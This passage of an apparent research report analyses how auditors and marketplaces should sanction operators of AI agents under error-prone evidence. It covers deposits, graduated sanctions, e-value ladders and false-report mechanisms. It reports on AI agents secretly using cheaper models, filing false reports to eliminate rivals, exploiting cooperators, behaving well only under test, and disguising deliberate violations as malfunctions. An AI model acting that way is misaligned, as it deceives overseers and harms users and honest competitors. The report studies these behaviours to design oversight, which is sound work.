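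Longer logs help in either situation. With 400 decisions and a threshold of 33, the accusation rates differ by about 90 percentage points, so a sanction of 1.12*g* is enough, which is smaller than any in the table. The expected wrongful sanction is about 0.004*g*, less than an honest operator would lose at a threshold of 19 with the shorter log.

### Deposits in paid AI services

Some AI services already set sanctions by formula. A provider that runs models for customers posts a deposit, called a stake, and the service reruns a random sample of its work. If a rerun shows that the provider used a cheaper model than promised, the service takes part of the deposit, which is known as slashing. With *a* for the chance of an audit, *f* for the fraction taken, *B* for the deposit and *g* for the saving from cheating, the usual condition is

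$$a f B \ge g$$

The condition contains neither error rate. If the audit can make mistakes, the left side has to be multiplied by (1 − *M* − *F*), as in the shopping example.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, include both errors. TAO checks neural networks run on other people's hardware, and allows for numerical noise by accepting results within a measured tolerance. Its condition for deterring a provider from using a cheaper model is

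$$s > \frac{g}{d-F}$$

where *d* is the chance of catching a cheating provider. If audits and challenges cover 5% of tasks and miss 0.1% of the cheating they examine, *d* is 4.995%. Without false accusations, the sanction has to be about 20 times the saving. A false-accusation rate of 1% raises this to 25 times, and at a rate of 5% no sanction is large enough.

These results are so sensitive because the formula applies the false-accusation rate to every task an honest provider completes. If only audited providers can be falsely accused, and 1% of them are, the sanction needs to be only 20.2 times the saving. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to know whether a measured error rate is per task or per audit.

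Yao and colleagues also require that a provider's pay cover its costs plus its expected loss from wrongful sanctions, since honest providers would otherwise leave. The sanction cannot exceed the deposit. In their tests, the measured tolerances produced no disputes against honest runs. Auditors of behaviour can't expect this, because two honest shopping logs differ much more than two honest runs of the same calculation.

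Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that the usual condition can fail even when audits make no mistakes, if a provider works for many rounds under one deposit. Suppose each penalty takes 20% of the deposit. After the first penalty only 80% is left, so the next penalty is smaller, but the provider still saves as much as before by cheating. If the deposit only just met the condition at the start, a provider that always cheats comes out ahead. To prevent this, the deposit must satisfy

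$$a f B \ge g\left(1+\frac{\delta a f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

*δ* is the weight the provider gives to the next round compared with this one, which mainly reflects the chance that the provider will still be in business. With audits in 1% of rounds and penalties of 20%, the deposit has to be about 4% larger than the usual condition requires if *δ* is 0.95, and about 40% larger if *δ* is 0.995.

Shang and colleagues calculate that always cheating would raise a provider's earnings by 1.5% to 8% at three existing services. These figures are doubtful because the formula behind them assumes that each deposit only just meets the usual condition. Elsewhere the paper puts deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward per query, and the saving from cheating at 15% to 40% of that reward. Even with the smallest deposit and the lowest audit rate (0.5%) and penalty (10% of the deposit) given for such services,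 the expected penalty is half the reward, which is enough to meet the stricter condition too. The theorem is a good reason to avoid a deposit that barely meets the usual condition, but it does not show that these services set their deposits that low.

Taking the whole deposit would solve the problem, because a provider caught once would lose all its future business. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, every cheating strategy then lost money. But an honest provider would also lose its deposit and future business after one false accusation. If an auditor checks an honest provider twice a year for ten years, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 11% at a threshold of 19 and 80% at 15. A gentler solution is to make providers restore the deposit after each penalty, which keeps later penalties as large as the first. Shang and colleagues propose grading sanctions by evidence, with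 more frequent audits and heavier penalties after suspicious conduct. They also keep deposits at risk for a time after a provider asks to leave. In their harshest simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

### Deviations small enough to pass

So far the operator has chosen between rates of 5% and 10%. In practice it can choose a rate in between, which earns less but carries a much smaller risk of accusation. If its agent recommends the sponsor 7% of the time, the operator earns two-fifths of the full gain, but at a threshold of 19 its chance of accusation is only about 10 percentage points higher than an honest operator's. Deterring this smaller deviation takes a sanction of almost 4*g*, compared with 1.61*g* for the larger one.

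A threshold of 15 has no such weakness here, since the sanction that deters the larger deviation also deters the smaller one. The case for strict thresholds is weaker if operators can choose how far to deviate. An auditor can respond by collecting longer logs or combining evidence from several audits. It should check that the sanction deters the smallest deviation its rule covers, as well as the obvious ones. Shang and colleagues' design sets a minimum deviation in advance.

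### Experiments with people and language models

Laboratory experiments support the prediction that both errors weaken deterrence, but their results differ on whether the two matter equally. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) let participants steal from one another under different combinations of error rates. Both errors reduced deterrence, wrongful convictions more than wrongful acquittals. One explanation is risk aversion, which the simple formula leaves out.

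*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2016) reports on a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund that benefits the whole group. Sanctions sometimes missed players who paid nothing and sometimes hit players who paid in full. The two errors reduced cooperation about equally, as the formula predicts. But when participants could choose which error to prevent, they preferred to prevent wrongful punishment.

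In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012), harsher punishment did not make up for bad evidence. Players in a 50-round public goods game could pay to punish one another, and in some groups a contribution had a 10% chance of being shown as no contribution. With accurate records, harsher punishment raised average earnings, even after its costs. With faulty records, ordinary punishment lowered earnings, and severe punishment only brought them back to about the level of groups that couldn't punish. The players decided for themselves whom to punish, so the experiment doesn't test a heavy sanction combined with a strict threshold.

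Language models respond to sanctions less predictably. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters simulated the residents of several countries. The simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the perceived severity of punishment increased. But the model was playing people, so it may have been reproducing what people usually do.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models as players in a public goods game and found that adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Some models punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before anyone had a record. This has the same effect as a high false-accusation rate, because contributing does not protect a player from punishment. A model with 32 billion parameters mostly punished low contributors instead, but cooperation still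 did not increase.

The type of model may also matter. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free riders or one that did not. Agents running GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents running models trained to reason chose the group without it and exploited the others.

In these games the punishment falls on the agent, but in an audit it falls on the operator. If the operator chose the deviation, the relevant calculation of gain and risk is the operator's. If the agent began favouring sponsors without the operator's knowledge, perhaps after a change of model, a sanction can work only by getting operators to test their agents more carefully. That is close to the choice in Demougin and Fluet's model, where people decide how much care to take before anything goes wrong.

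## Scaling sanctions to accumulated evidence

So far this report has usually considered an auditor with one log and one sanction to impose or withhold. A marketplace that watches an agent all year gains evidence with every comparison, and it can respond with anything from an email to a public finding. Scholars disagree about whether weaker evidence should ever bring a lighter punishment. Repeatedly checking a growing log also creates a new risk for honest operators.

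### Repetition, seriousness and strength of evidence

"Graduated sanctions" usually means penalties that rise with repeated offences. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation, found that long-lasting arrangements tend to punish a first offence lightly and later ones more heavily. Penalties can also rise with seriousness, so that an operator is penalised more if its agent empties a bank account than if it favours a sponsor. When sanctions are graded by evidence instead, two operators accused of the same deviation receive different sanctions because the auditor is surer about one of them.

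In practice, repeated violations also add to the evidence of deviation. *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (Teichman, 2017) describes the economist Ariel Rubinstein's explanation that courts punish repeat offenders more because a longer record makes a court more certain that the defendant is guilty. Suppose the shopping agent makes 17 sponsored recommendations in each of two audits. At a 5% base rate, one such log gives a 26% probability of deviation. The two logs together have a likelihood ratio of 44, which raises the probability to 70%.

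### The case for grading by evidence

Lando (2004), in *The Size of the Sanction*, argues that a sanction deters offenders only when it falls on people who committed the offence, so sanctions should be heavier when guilt is more certain. In his example, guilt is 90% certain in half of the cases and 99% certain in the other half. Instead of three years in every case, a court could impose one year in the weaker cases and five in the stronger ones. The total time served would stay the same, but an offender's expected sentence would rise by about 3%, and the expected time served by innocent people would fall by more than half.

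The gain is similar for the shopping agent. Suppose the auditor fines every operator whose log has 17 or more sponsored recommendations $100,000. A deviating operator then pays $79,300 per audit on average, and an honest one pays $2,400. If the auditor instead fines operators $50,000 for counts of 17 to 20 and $140,000 for 21 or more, a deviating operator still pays $79,300 on average, but an honest one pays only $1,300. The honest operator's average falls because 95% of accused honest operators have counts of 17 to 20, compared with 44% of accused deviating operators.

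*The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2019) shows that a court that gives everyone it convicts the same sentence can sometimes do better by shortening the sentences of those convicted on weaker evidence. The best single sentence balances the benefit of punishing the guilty against the harm to the innocent, averaged over all convictions. People convicted on weaker evidence are more often innocent than the average, so that sentence is too long for them, and the court can shorten it without changing anyone else's. The result holds for any base rate and any attitude to risk, but it assumes that the original sentence was below the legal maximum.

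In *Justice In-Between*, Picinali (2019) uses decision theory to defend an intermediate verdict with its own, lighter sanction. For example, in the five-to-one case, where wrongly exposing an honest operator does 5 units of harm and missing a deviation does 1, the auditor needs an 83% probability of deviation to expose an operator. Suppose the auditor can also suspend operators, which does 1 unit of harm if the operator is honest and still lets through 0.3 units if it isn't. Suspension then does the least expected harm when the probability of deviation is between 59% and 93%. The auditor therefore suspends some operators it would have left alone, and needs a probability of 93% instead of 83% to expose one.

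Teichman adds two arguments about behaviour. First, some offenders expect that nobody will prove their guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, perhaps because they operate near the edge of the law, so the threat of a heavy sentence doesn't deter them. A lighter sanction on weaker evidence gives them some reason to stop. The operator whose agent favours sponsors 7% of the time is in a similar position, because the agent usually passes a test with a threshold of 19. Second, people who learn about risks from experience tend to ignore rare events, so frequent mild sanctions may influence them more than rare severe ones.

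Criminal law already scales punishment to the strength of the evidence to some extent. Teichman argues that legislatures do this by creating lesser offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter penalties. Siegel and Strulovici cite a survey of American jurors in death penalty cases, in which lingering doubt about guilt was the most important reason for leniency.

### Objections to punishing on partial proof

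The most obvious objection to scaling sanctions with the evidence is that people who did the same thing should receive the same punishment. Lando replies that courts already acquit some offenders and harshly punish others for the same act. A single threshold creates the sharpest inequality, because an operator with 18 sponsored recommendations may face no sanction while one with 19 faces the full sanction.

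A more serious objection is that letting a state punish people who are only probably guilty gives it the power to punish far more people. Siegel and Strulovici answer this by keeping the set of convicted people the same and only reducing sentences. But their answer doesn't justify new sanctions below the old threshold, such as the suspensions in the example above.

Picinali's later book, *Justice in-between*, addresses the claim that intermediate verdicts violate the presumption of innocence. According to Leverick's (2023) review, *Federico Picinali, Justice In-Between*, Picinali proposes a "conditional acquittal" for defendants who come close to conviction. Prosecutors could try them again if new evidence appeared, whereas a full acquittal would be final. Picinali wants the intermediate treatment to be harder on the guilty than on the innocent, and the prospect of new evidence should worry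 the guilty more. Extra audits fit this aim well because they take up some of an honest operator's staff time but threaten a deviating operator with discovery.

Leverick worries that jurors would use the middle verdict to avoid a difficult decision. She also doubts that much room would remain for convictions, since English courts already tell jurors to be sure before they convict. A middle option can raise the threshold for the most severe one, as in the suspension example, where it rose from 83% to 93%. An auditor can at least prevent evasive compromises by setting the threshold for each sanction in advance.

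Lando also takes seriously the objections that courts could lose legitimacy by admitting that they punish on probabilities, and that the stigma of a conviction is useful only if people know what a conviction means. Auditors have a similar problem. Investors in Karpoff and colleagues' sample reacted about as badly to an informal inquiry as to a formal investigation, so publishing a finding of "probable deviation" might do as much damage as publishing a proven one. Sanctions based on weaker evidence should therefore stay private where possible.

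Publishing degrees of innocence is risky for the same reason. Scottish courts long had two kinds of acquittal, "not guilty" and "not proven". Siegel and Strulovici find that such a split helps if it frees clearly innocent people from a stigma that all acquitted people would otherwise bear. If acquittal carries no stigma, the split creates one for people in the "not proven" group, some of whom are innocent. An auditor that publicly clears some operators and calls other cases inconclusive would cast suspicion on the operators it didn't clear.

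### The case for a single threshold

Lando could have taken his argument further. If moving half of the fine from weak logs to strong ones helps honest operators, moving all of it should help them more. Suppose the auditor imposes nothing at 17 to 20 sponsored recommendations and $180,000 at 21 or more. A deviating operator still pays $79,300 on average, but an honest one now pays only about $210. The auditor is back to a single sanction and a single threshold, both higher than before. Teichman acknowledges this reply and credits it to the legal scholar Talia Fisher.

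Sanctions usually have a maximum, though, set by law or by what the operator can pay. Suppose it is $140,000. To deter deviation at the least cost to honest operators, the auditor should first impose the maximum on operators whose logs have the highest likelihood ratios, because those fines hit the most deviating operators for each honest one. It then moves to the next highest ratio, and stops when the fines are enough to deter deviation. Here it would fine $140,000 to every operator with 20 or more sponsored recommendations and to a randomly chosen third of those with exactly 19. An honest operator would pay about $520 on average, compared with $1,300 under the graded fines, which have the same maximum.

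Siegel and Strulovici (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Judicial Mechanism Design*. If a guilty defendant's expected loss is held fixed, innocent defendants are harmed least by imposing no sanction when the evidence is below a cutoff and the maximum sanction when it is above. The result doesn't require that doubling a fine double the operator's loss, because the same loss that harms an innocent operator also deters a guilty one. But it does assume that society is no more averse to rare, very severe wrongful sanctions than the people at risk of them. If bankrupting an honest operator also ruins its employees and users, an auditor may reasonably prefer smaller sanctions even if they deter less.

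Their system also depends on letting defendants confess before the evidence comes in. Suppose the auditor uses a threshold of 19 and a sanction of $418,000. A deviating operator that contests the charge loses about $262,000 on average, so it would accept a fixed penalty slightly below that. An honest operator expects to lose only $2,400 and would contest. In this model every guilty defendant confesses, so everyone convicted at trial is innocent. The court has to commit to punishing them anyway, as it would with a threshold that deterred every operator, and few auditors could defend that in public. The model also assumes that defendants know whether they are guilty, but an operator may not have noticed that a model update changed its agent's rankings.

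The two papers by Siegel and Strulovici reach different conclusions largely because of their different assumptions about confessions. If guilty people also go to trial, the court's sentences have to give them what they deserve as well as deter them. A court that thinks the maximum sentence is more than a guilty person deserves will choose a lower one for its surest cases, and can then choose an even lower one for doubtful cases.

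A single threshold is the better choice when the aim is deterrence and the auditor can enforce a heavy sanction. Graded sanctions are better when punishment must not exceed what the deviation deserves, or when severe mistakes do disproportionate harm. They are also better when the lighter measures do something besides punish. A private query or an extra audit produces evidence, and a suspension protects users. An auditor can use all three at lower thresholds and still reserve punishment for one high threshold.

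### Why repeated checks catch honest operators

An auditor with a range of responses will want to check the log often, but an ordinary significance test doesn't account for repeated checks. A 5% cap on false accusations holds only if the auditor applies the test once. If the auditor repeats it each week as the log grows, every check adds another chance of falsely accusing an honest operator, and the auditor doesn't withdraw an accusation when the next week's log looks better.

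In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated how much repeated checks raise a test's false-alarm rate. If the rate is the standard 5% for a single check, ten evenly spaced checks raise it to 19%, and fifty raise it to 32%. With enough checks, the rate approaches 100%, so every honest agent would eventually cross the threshold by chance. This happens because an honest agent's share of sponsored recommendations settles toward 5%, but the test's threshold also moves toward 5%, at about the same speed as the random variation shrinks.

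Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with a test designed for evidence that arrives one item at a time. The auditor updates the likelihood ratio after every decision. It accuses the operator if the ratio reaches an upper limit, clears it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues. With *F* and *M* again for the false-accusation and missed-deviation rates, the limits are approximately

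$$\text{accuse at }\frac{1-M}{F},\qquad \text{clear at }\frac{M}{1-F}$$

To limit false accusations to 1% and missed deviations to 10%, the auditor accuses when the likelihood ratio of deviation to honesty reaches 90 and clears when it falls to about 0.1. Under Wald's approximations, the test takes an average of about 130 decisions if the shopping agent is honest and 185 if it deviates. A fixed-length log would need well over 300. But Wald's test ends when it clears the operator, and a marketplace has to keep monitoring in case the agent deviates later.

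### E-values as fair bets

An auditor can keep checking indefinitely if it uses an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most one for an honest operator. The likelihood ratio qualifies. With the factors used earlier for sponsored and ordinary recommendations, an honest shopping agent's next decision multiplies the ratio on average by

$$0.05\times 2+0.95\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}=1$$

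The ratio therefore behaves like the auditor's money if the auditor starts with $1 and makes only fair bets that the agent deviates. Suppose the auditor stops as soon as it has $100. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average, so across many honest operators the auditor still ends up with an average of $1. If it reached $100 with more than 1% of those operators, those cases alone would bring the average above $1, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. In general, the chance that an honest operator's ratio ever reaches *x* is at most 1/*x*, however often the auditor checks. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939.

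This bound still assumes that the auditor decided in advance which sanction each level of evidence would bring. But a marketplace might see a startling log and then decide to punish the operator severely to deter others. Peter Grünwald's *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2024) shows that, unlike ordinary significance levels, e-values can handle sanctions chosen this way.

Suppose an honest operator loses 20 units under a sanction that requires significance at the 5% level, and 100 units under one that requires the 1% level. If the auditor uses only one of these rules, an honest operator loses 1 unit on average. But if the auditor reads the log and then picks the heaviest sanction the evidence allows, 4% of honest operators lose 20 units and 1% lose 100, for an average loss of 1.8. Adding a sanction ten times as heavy at a level ten times as strict raises the average by another 0.9, and the auditor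 could keep adding such sanctions, so the average loss has no upper limit.

The auditor may choose any sanction whose severity, in units, is no larger than the e-value. Sanctions on an honest operator then average at most 1 unit, because an honest operator's e-value averages at most 1. This guarantee covers a single decision based on the e-value at that moment. It doesn't hold if the auditor instead uses the highest e-value the log ever reached.

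### A ladder with four steps

A sanction ladder ties each response to a level of evidence. In the ladder below, each step adds to the burden of the earlier steps. The counts show which step the shopping agent would be on after 200 decisions.

| Step | E-value needed | Sponsored recommendations in 200 | Honest operators who ever reach it | Probability of deviation at a 5% base rate | Added cost in units |
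|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 5 | 17 | At most 20% | 21% | 1 |
| Extra audits | 20 | 19 | At most 5% | 51% | 10 |
| Suspension | 100 | 21 | At most 1% | 84% | 100 |
| Exposure | 1,000 | 24 | At most 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 |

The probabilities of deviation are for an operator that has only just reached the step. To find the most that an honest operator can expect to lose, the auditor multiplies each added cost by the chance of reaching that step:

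$$\frac{1}{5}+\frac{10}{20}+\frac{100}{100}+\frac{1000}{1000}=2.7$$

This limit covers the total expected burden over the ladder's entire period of use, however many times the auditor checks. If exposure adds $2 million, which is within the earlier range, a unit is $2,000 and the expected burden is at most $5,400. Exposing operators at an e-value of 20 would raise the limit for exposure alone to 50 units, or $100,000.

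The cheapest step needs the most care because it affects the largest number of honest operators. Earlier estimates put the cost of a private query at $5,000 to $60,000. At $30,000, a query would cost 15 units and add up to 3 units to the expected burden, more than all four steps in the table combined. At this level, the auditor should send a short request for an explanation and not require a formal legal reply.

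The ladder also catches more deviating operators than a single strict test. An auditor who required 24 sponsored recommendations in one log of 200 would miss about 80% of the agents that deviate at a rate of 10%. If the auditor keeps adding to the log, every agent that continues to deviate at that rate eventually reaches 1,000, after about 350 decisions on average.

These guarantees hold only if the stated rate is right. If a sponsor's price cut raises an honest agent's rate to 8%, as in the earlier example, the evidence against the agent will tend to grow and will reach the exposure step after about 1,200 decisions on average. The query lets the operator point out the price cut long before then, but this helps only if the auditor corrects the calculation after receiving a good explanation.

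Smaller deviations create the opposite problem, because evidence measured against a suspected rate of 10% tends to fall when the actual rate is 7%. The agent could then deviate for years without reaching the top threshold. The auditor can fix this by splitting its initial $1 between a bet that the rate is 10% and a bet that it is 7%. The total is still an e-value, so the limits for honest operators don't change. An agent deviating at 7% would then reach 1,000 after about 2,000 decisions, a small sample for an agent that makes 100,000 comparisons a week.

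### Reversing steps and retiring old evidence

If an honest operator reaches a step by bad luck, its e-value will usually fall again. For the shopping agent, about 180 more honest decisions bring the e-value from 100 down to 5. The auditor should lift a suspension when the evidence no longer supports it, perhaps at an e-value well below 100 so the agent doesn't go in and out of suspension. A suspended agent makes no live decisions, so the auditor has to supply test comparisons, and should disguise them in case the operator behaves well only during tests. Exposure comes last partly because the auditor cannot take it back.

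An operator could also build up a good record and then exploit it. After 1,000 honest decisions, the e-value is typically far below one in a million. If the agent then starts deviating at a 10% rate, the e-value takes about 800 decisions just to return to 1.

The auditor can prevent this by letting old evidence expire and starting again at 1 every three months. But each restart creates another chance that an honest operator will be exposed through bad luck. Over ten years, 40 restarts would raise the limit on the share of honest operators exposed from 0.1% to 4%. The auditor can keep the limit at 0.1% by dividing the initial $1 equally among the 40 periods and adding up the results, but an agent that starts deviating in a later period will then take roughly 180 more decisions to reach each step.

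When evidence expires should also depend on what it is used for. A log from before a model update is weak evidence of whether the current agent is safe to use, so it is a poor reason to suspend the agent. The log remains good evidence that the operator broke its stated policy at the time, and the auditor can still sanction the operator for that.

A clearance should not be permanent either. Leverick criticises Picinali's proposal because it would have prevented the retrial of the men who murdered Stephen Lawrence. A court acquitted them when the evidence was weak, and they were convicted only after new techniques uncovered strong forensic evidence. An auditor that clears an operator based on a short log should likewise be free to reopen the case.

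### When to continue a case

The ladder starts extra audits at an e-value of 20 in every case, but the best point depends on what the audits cost. Kaplow derives a rule for deciding whether to continue a case when operators respond to the prospect of investigation. Let *c(e)* be the cost of continuing a case with evidence *e*, and let *n<sub>D</sub>(e)* and *n<sub>S</sub>(e)* measure how strongly continuing such cases deters deviations and chills honest activity. As before, *G* is the gain from each deviation deterred and *L* the loss from each honest act chilled. The auditor should continue if

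$$LR(e) > \frac{n_S(e)\,L+P(S)\,c(e)}{n_D(e)\,G-P(D)\,c(e)}$$

Without the cost terms, this has the same form as Kaplow's rule for a final decision. The cost appears twice because the auditor incurs it whether the operator is honest or not. Including the cost also brings back the base rate, which had dropped out of the final-decision rule, because the total cost depends on how many operators of each kind the auditor investigates.

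Suppose that 5% of operators deviate, the loss from chilling is 1 unit and the gain from deterrence is 2. If the burden of continuing is half a unit, the auditor should continue whenever the likelihood ratio is above 0.75, even though a ratio between 0.75 and 1 slightly favours the operator. If the burden is 10 units, the ratio has to be above 7.

Under this rule, a weaker case can be worth pursuing when a stronger one isn't. In Kaplow's example, a case with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 should continue because it needs only 1.8, while a case with a ratio of 3.7 should end because it needs 5.6. The required ratio depends partly on the evidence itself, which helps predict how expensive the next stage will be and how likely it is to end in a sanction. Being investigated is also a burden, so continuing a case deters harmful conduct and chills legitimate conduct to some extent even if no sanction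 follows.

An auditor can combine this rule with the ladder, because the 1/*x* limit holds whatever the auditor's reason for collecting more evidence or stopping. For a shopping agent, where another 200 comparisons are easy to run, the auditor can start extra audits well before the evidence reaches 20. It can wait longer if each audit requires access to confidential records. The auditor would have to recalculate the expected burden for the lower step, but the limits on suspension and exposure would stay the same.

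### Quarantine for broken agents

Some agents break their stated policy because they malfunction, and punishing their operators may do little good. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for communities of AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, and these rules treat malfunctions separately. Agents that break the rules face warnings, then limits on how much they can do, then loss of privileges, and finally a ban. Serious violations, such as secretly coordinating with other agents, count for more than bad contributions. The penalties therefore depend on how often and how seriously an agent breaks the rules, and not directly on the strength of the evidence.

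Many agents don't remember earlier sessions, so a warning may not change what they do. Johnson's system enforces its restrictions directly, which limits the harm an agent can do even if the agent learns nothing from them. At the higher sanction levels, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair it.

An agent that seems to be malfunctioning goes into quarantine instead of onto the ordinary ladder of sanctions. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but nothing goes on its disciplinary record. The quarantine has a time limit, after which an agent that still isn't working moves to the ladder. If the community later learns that an agent it punished was broken, it can correct that agent's record.

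Johnson treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of bad intent. This would often mislead the auditor of a shopping agent, because a software fault can also be systematic. If a sponsor's share doubles, the log looks the same whether the cause is a ranking error or a secret payment. An operator could also add random mistakes to make deliberate violations look like a malfunction. Suspending the agent protects users in either case, so the auditor can suspend it before knowing the cause and investigate the operator's intent before imposing a fine.

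The protocol also gives old evidence less weight while an agent is inactive. An agent's reputation is its share of good outcomes, and good and bad outcomes lose weight at the same rate. In the simulated version, a record of eight good outcomes and two bad ones counts as about four and one after 70 idle rounds. The score stays at 80%, so an agent can't improve a bad reputation by waiting, but new behaviour then changes the score faster.

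If the number of violations needed for a sanction stays the same, counting them over a longer window makes honest agents more likely to be punished, because their occasional errors have more time to add up. Johnson argues that a long window, 50 rounds in the simulation, protects these agents, but it does so only if the required number of violations rises enough to compensate.

The simulation provides no evidence about whether the graduated sanctions work, because they never triggered. Johnson ran 100 simulated agents, including honest, malicious and broken ones, 30 times in each of two scenarios, and reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents were wrongly sanctioned in one scenario and 6.8% in the other. Removing the sanctions changed none of the results, including these rates, so the rates cannot measure sanctions the system imposed. An auditor should not use them to estimate how often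 graduated sanctions would punish honest operators.

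## Making accusers answer for false reports

Auditors can't watch every agent, so many cases begin with a report. Cloudflare, for example, investigated Perplexity after customers complained. Some reports come from competitors, who gain if the auditor exposes a rival. The auditor has to judge how reliable each reporter is and decide what reporters should lose when they are wrong.

### What a report is worth as evidence

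A report's likelihood ratio is the share of deviating agents its author reports, divided by the share of honest agents they report. Suppose a customer reports 40% of the deviating agents they use and 2% of the honest ones. Their report has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability of deviation from a 5% base rate to 51%. A competitor that reports 60% of deviating agents and 30% of honest ones catches more deviations, but its report has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability to less than 10%. A report from a competitor that reports every agent has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability at 5%.

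A competitor can also make weak evidence look strong by choosing what to submit. Suppose it tests the shopping agent in 50 batches of 200 comparisons and sends the auditor only the worst batch. An honest agent makes 18 or more sponsored recommendations in only 1.2% of batches, but it has about a 45% chance of doing so in at least one of the 50. A deviating agent will almost certainly do so at least once. A count of 18 or more in the submitted batch therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with about 60 if the auditor had collected a single batch itself. The auditor should treat the report as a reason to collect its own log.

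### An experiment with agents that report each other

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests what happens in three simulations when competing agents can report each other. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake, and everyone loses if the stock collapses. Each simulation has written rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. The only penalty is removal, after which an agent earns nothing.

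Half of the agents in each run were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They trained the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents ran the ordinary model with one of three instructions: to win at all costs; to win, with a hint about misusing reports; or explicitly to use reports as a weapon.

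In the simplest mechanism, Naive, any report removes its target. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the agents were acting strategically, since an advertiser gains from removing any competitor, while a fisher gains most from removing those who overfish. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors.

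Agents told to win at all costs showed the opposite pattern. They filed only modestly more false reports in the first two simulations, but in the fishing simulation they reported others so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds. An auditor therefore can't predict how much false reporting will occur just by knowing the incentives.

### Five ways to handle a report

The other four mechanisms use a very small language model as a verifier. It reads the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason, then confirms or rejects the report. Under Checked, a confirmed report removes the target, but a reporter whose report is rejected loses nothing and can try again in the next round. Backfire works the same way, except that a rejected report removes the reporter.

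RepVote gives each reporter a reputation. Each report adds its author's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the target only when the score reaches 2/3. EscRepVote works the same way, but each false report costs its author more than the last. For a reporter with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones, the reputations are

$$\rho_{\text{RepVote}}=\frac{2+v}{3+v+f},\qquad \rho_{\text{EscRepVote}}=\frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

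A newcomer starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check.

| Reporter's record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One false report | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two false reports | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| Confirmed reports then needed to return to 2/3 | 4 | 18 |

Under RepVote, a reporter can mix true and false reports and keep its reputation. It can file 100 false reports out of 300 and still end with a reputation of at least 2/3. Under EscRepVote, it can file only 9 false reports out of 300 and still end at or above that level.

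Ye and Steinhardt score each mechanism by comparing the shares of bad and good agents it removes as the run goes on. Random removal scores 1, and a score below 1 means the mechanism removes good agents faster than bad ones.

| Simulation | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
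| Advertising | Hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising | Told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
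| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. In eight settings, it also used less compute for verification than Checked did. Backfire came first in five settings, compared with four for EscRepVote, and scored 6.83 against chatbots told to misuse reports. But it scored 0.72 against fine-tuned chatbots, the lowest result in the table.

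All five of Backfire's wins came against agents whose instructions encouraged them to misuse reports. When bad agents file many false reports, a rejected report is strong evidence that its author is bad. When they file fewer, a larger share of the rejected reports comes from good agents who made a mistake or whose accurate reports the verifier rejected. An auditor that doesn't know which kind of reporter it faces would be safer with EscRepVote.

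A mechanism can also score high while removing very few agents. One that steadily removes 30% of bad agents and 10% of good ones scores 3, while one that removes 90% and 45% scores 2. Chance also affects the scores. Against fine-tuned advertisers, EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the table, which used eight random seeds, and 3.40 in a separate test with four, so small differences between mechanisms mean little.

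Another language model decided which agents had really broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some of the reports counted as false were probably true. The simulations also leave out newcomers and agents that try to deceive the verifier. In a real market, a reporter with a ruined reputation could open a new account and start again at 2/3.

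### Leaving room for honest mistakes

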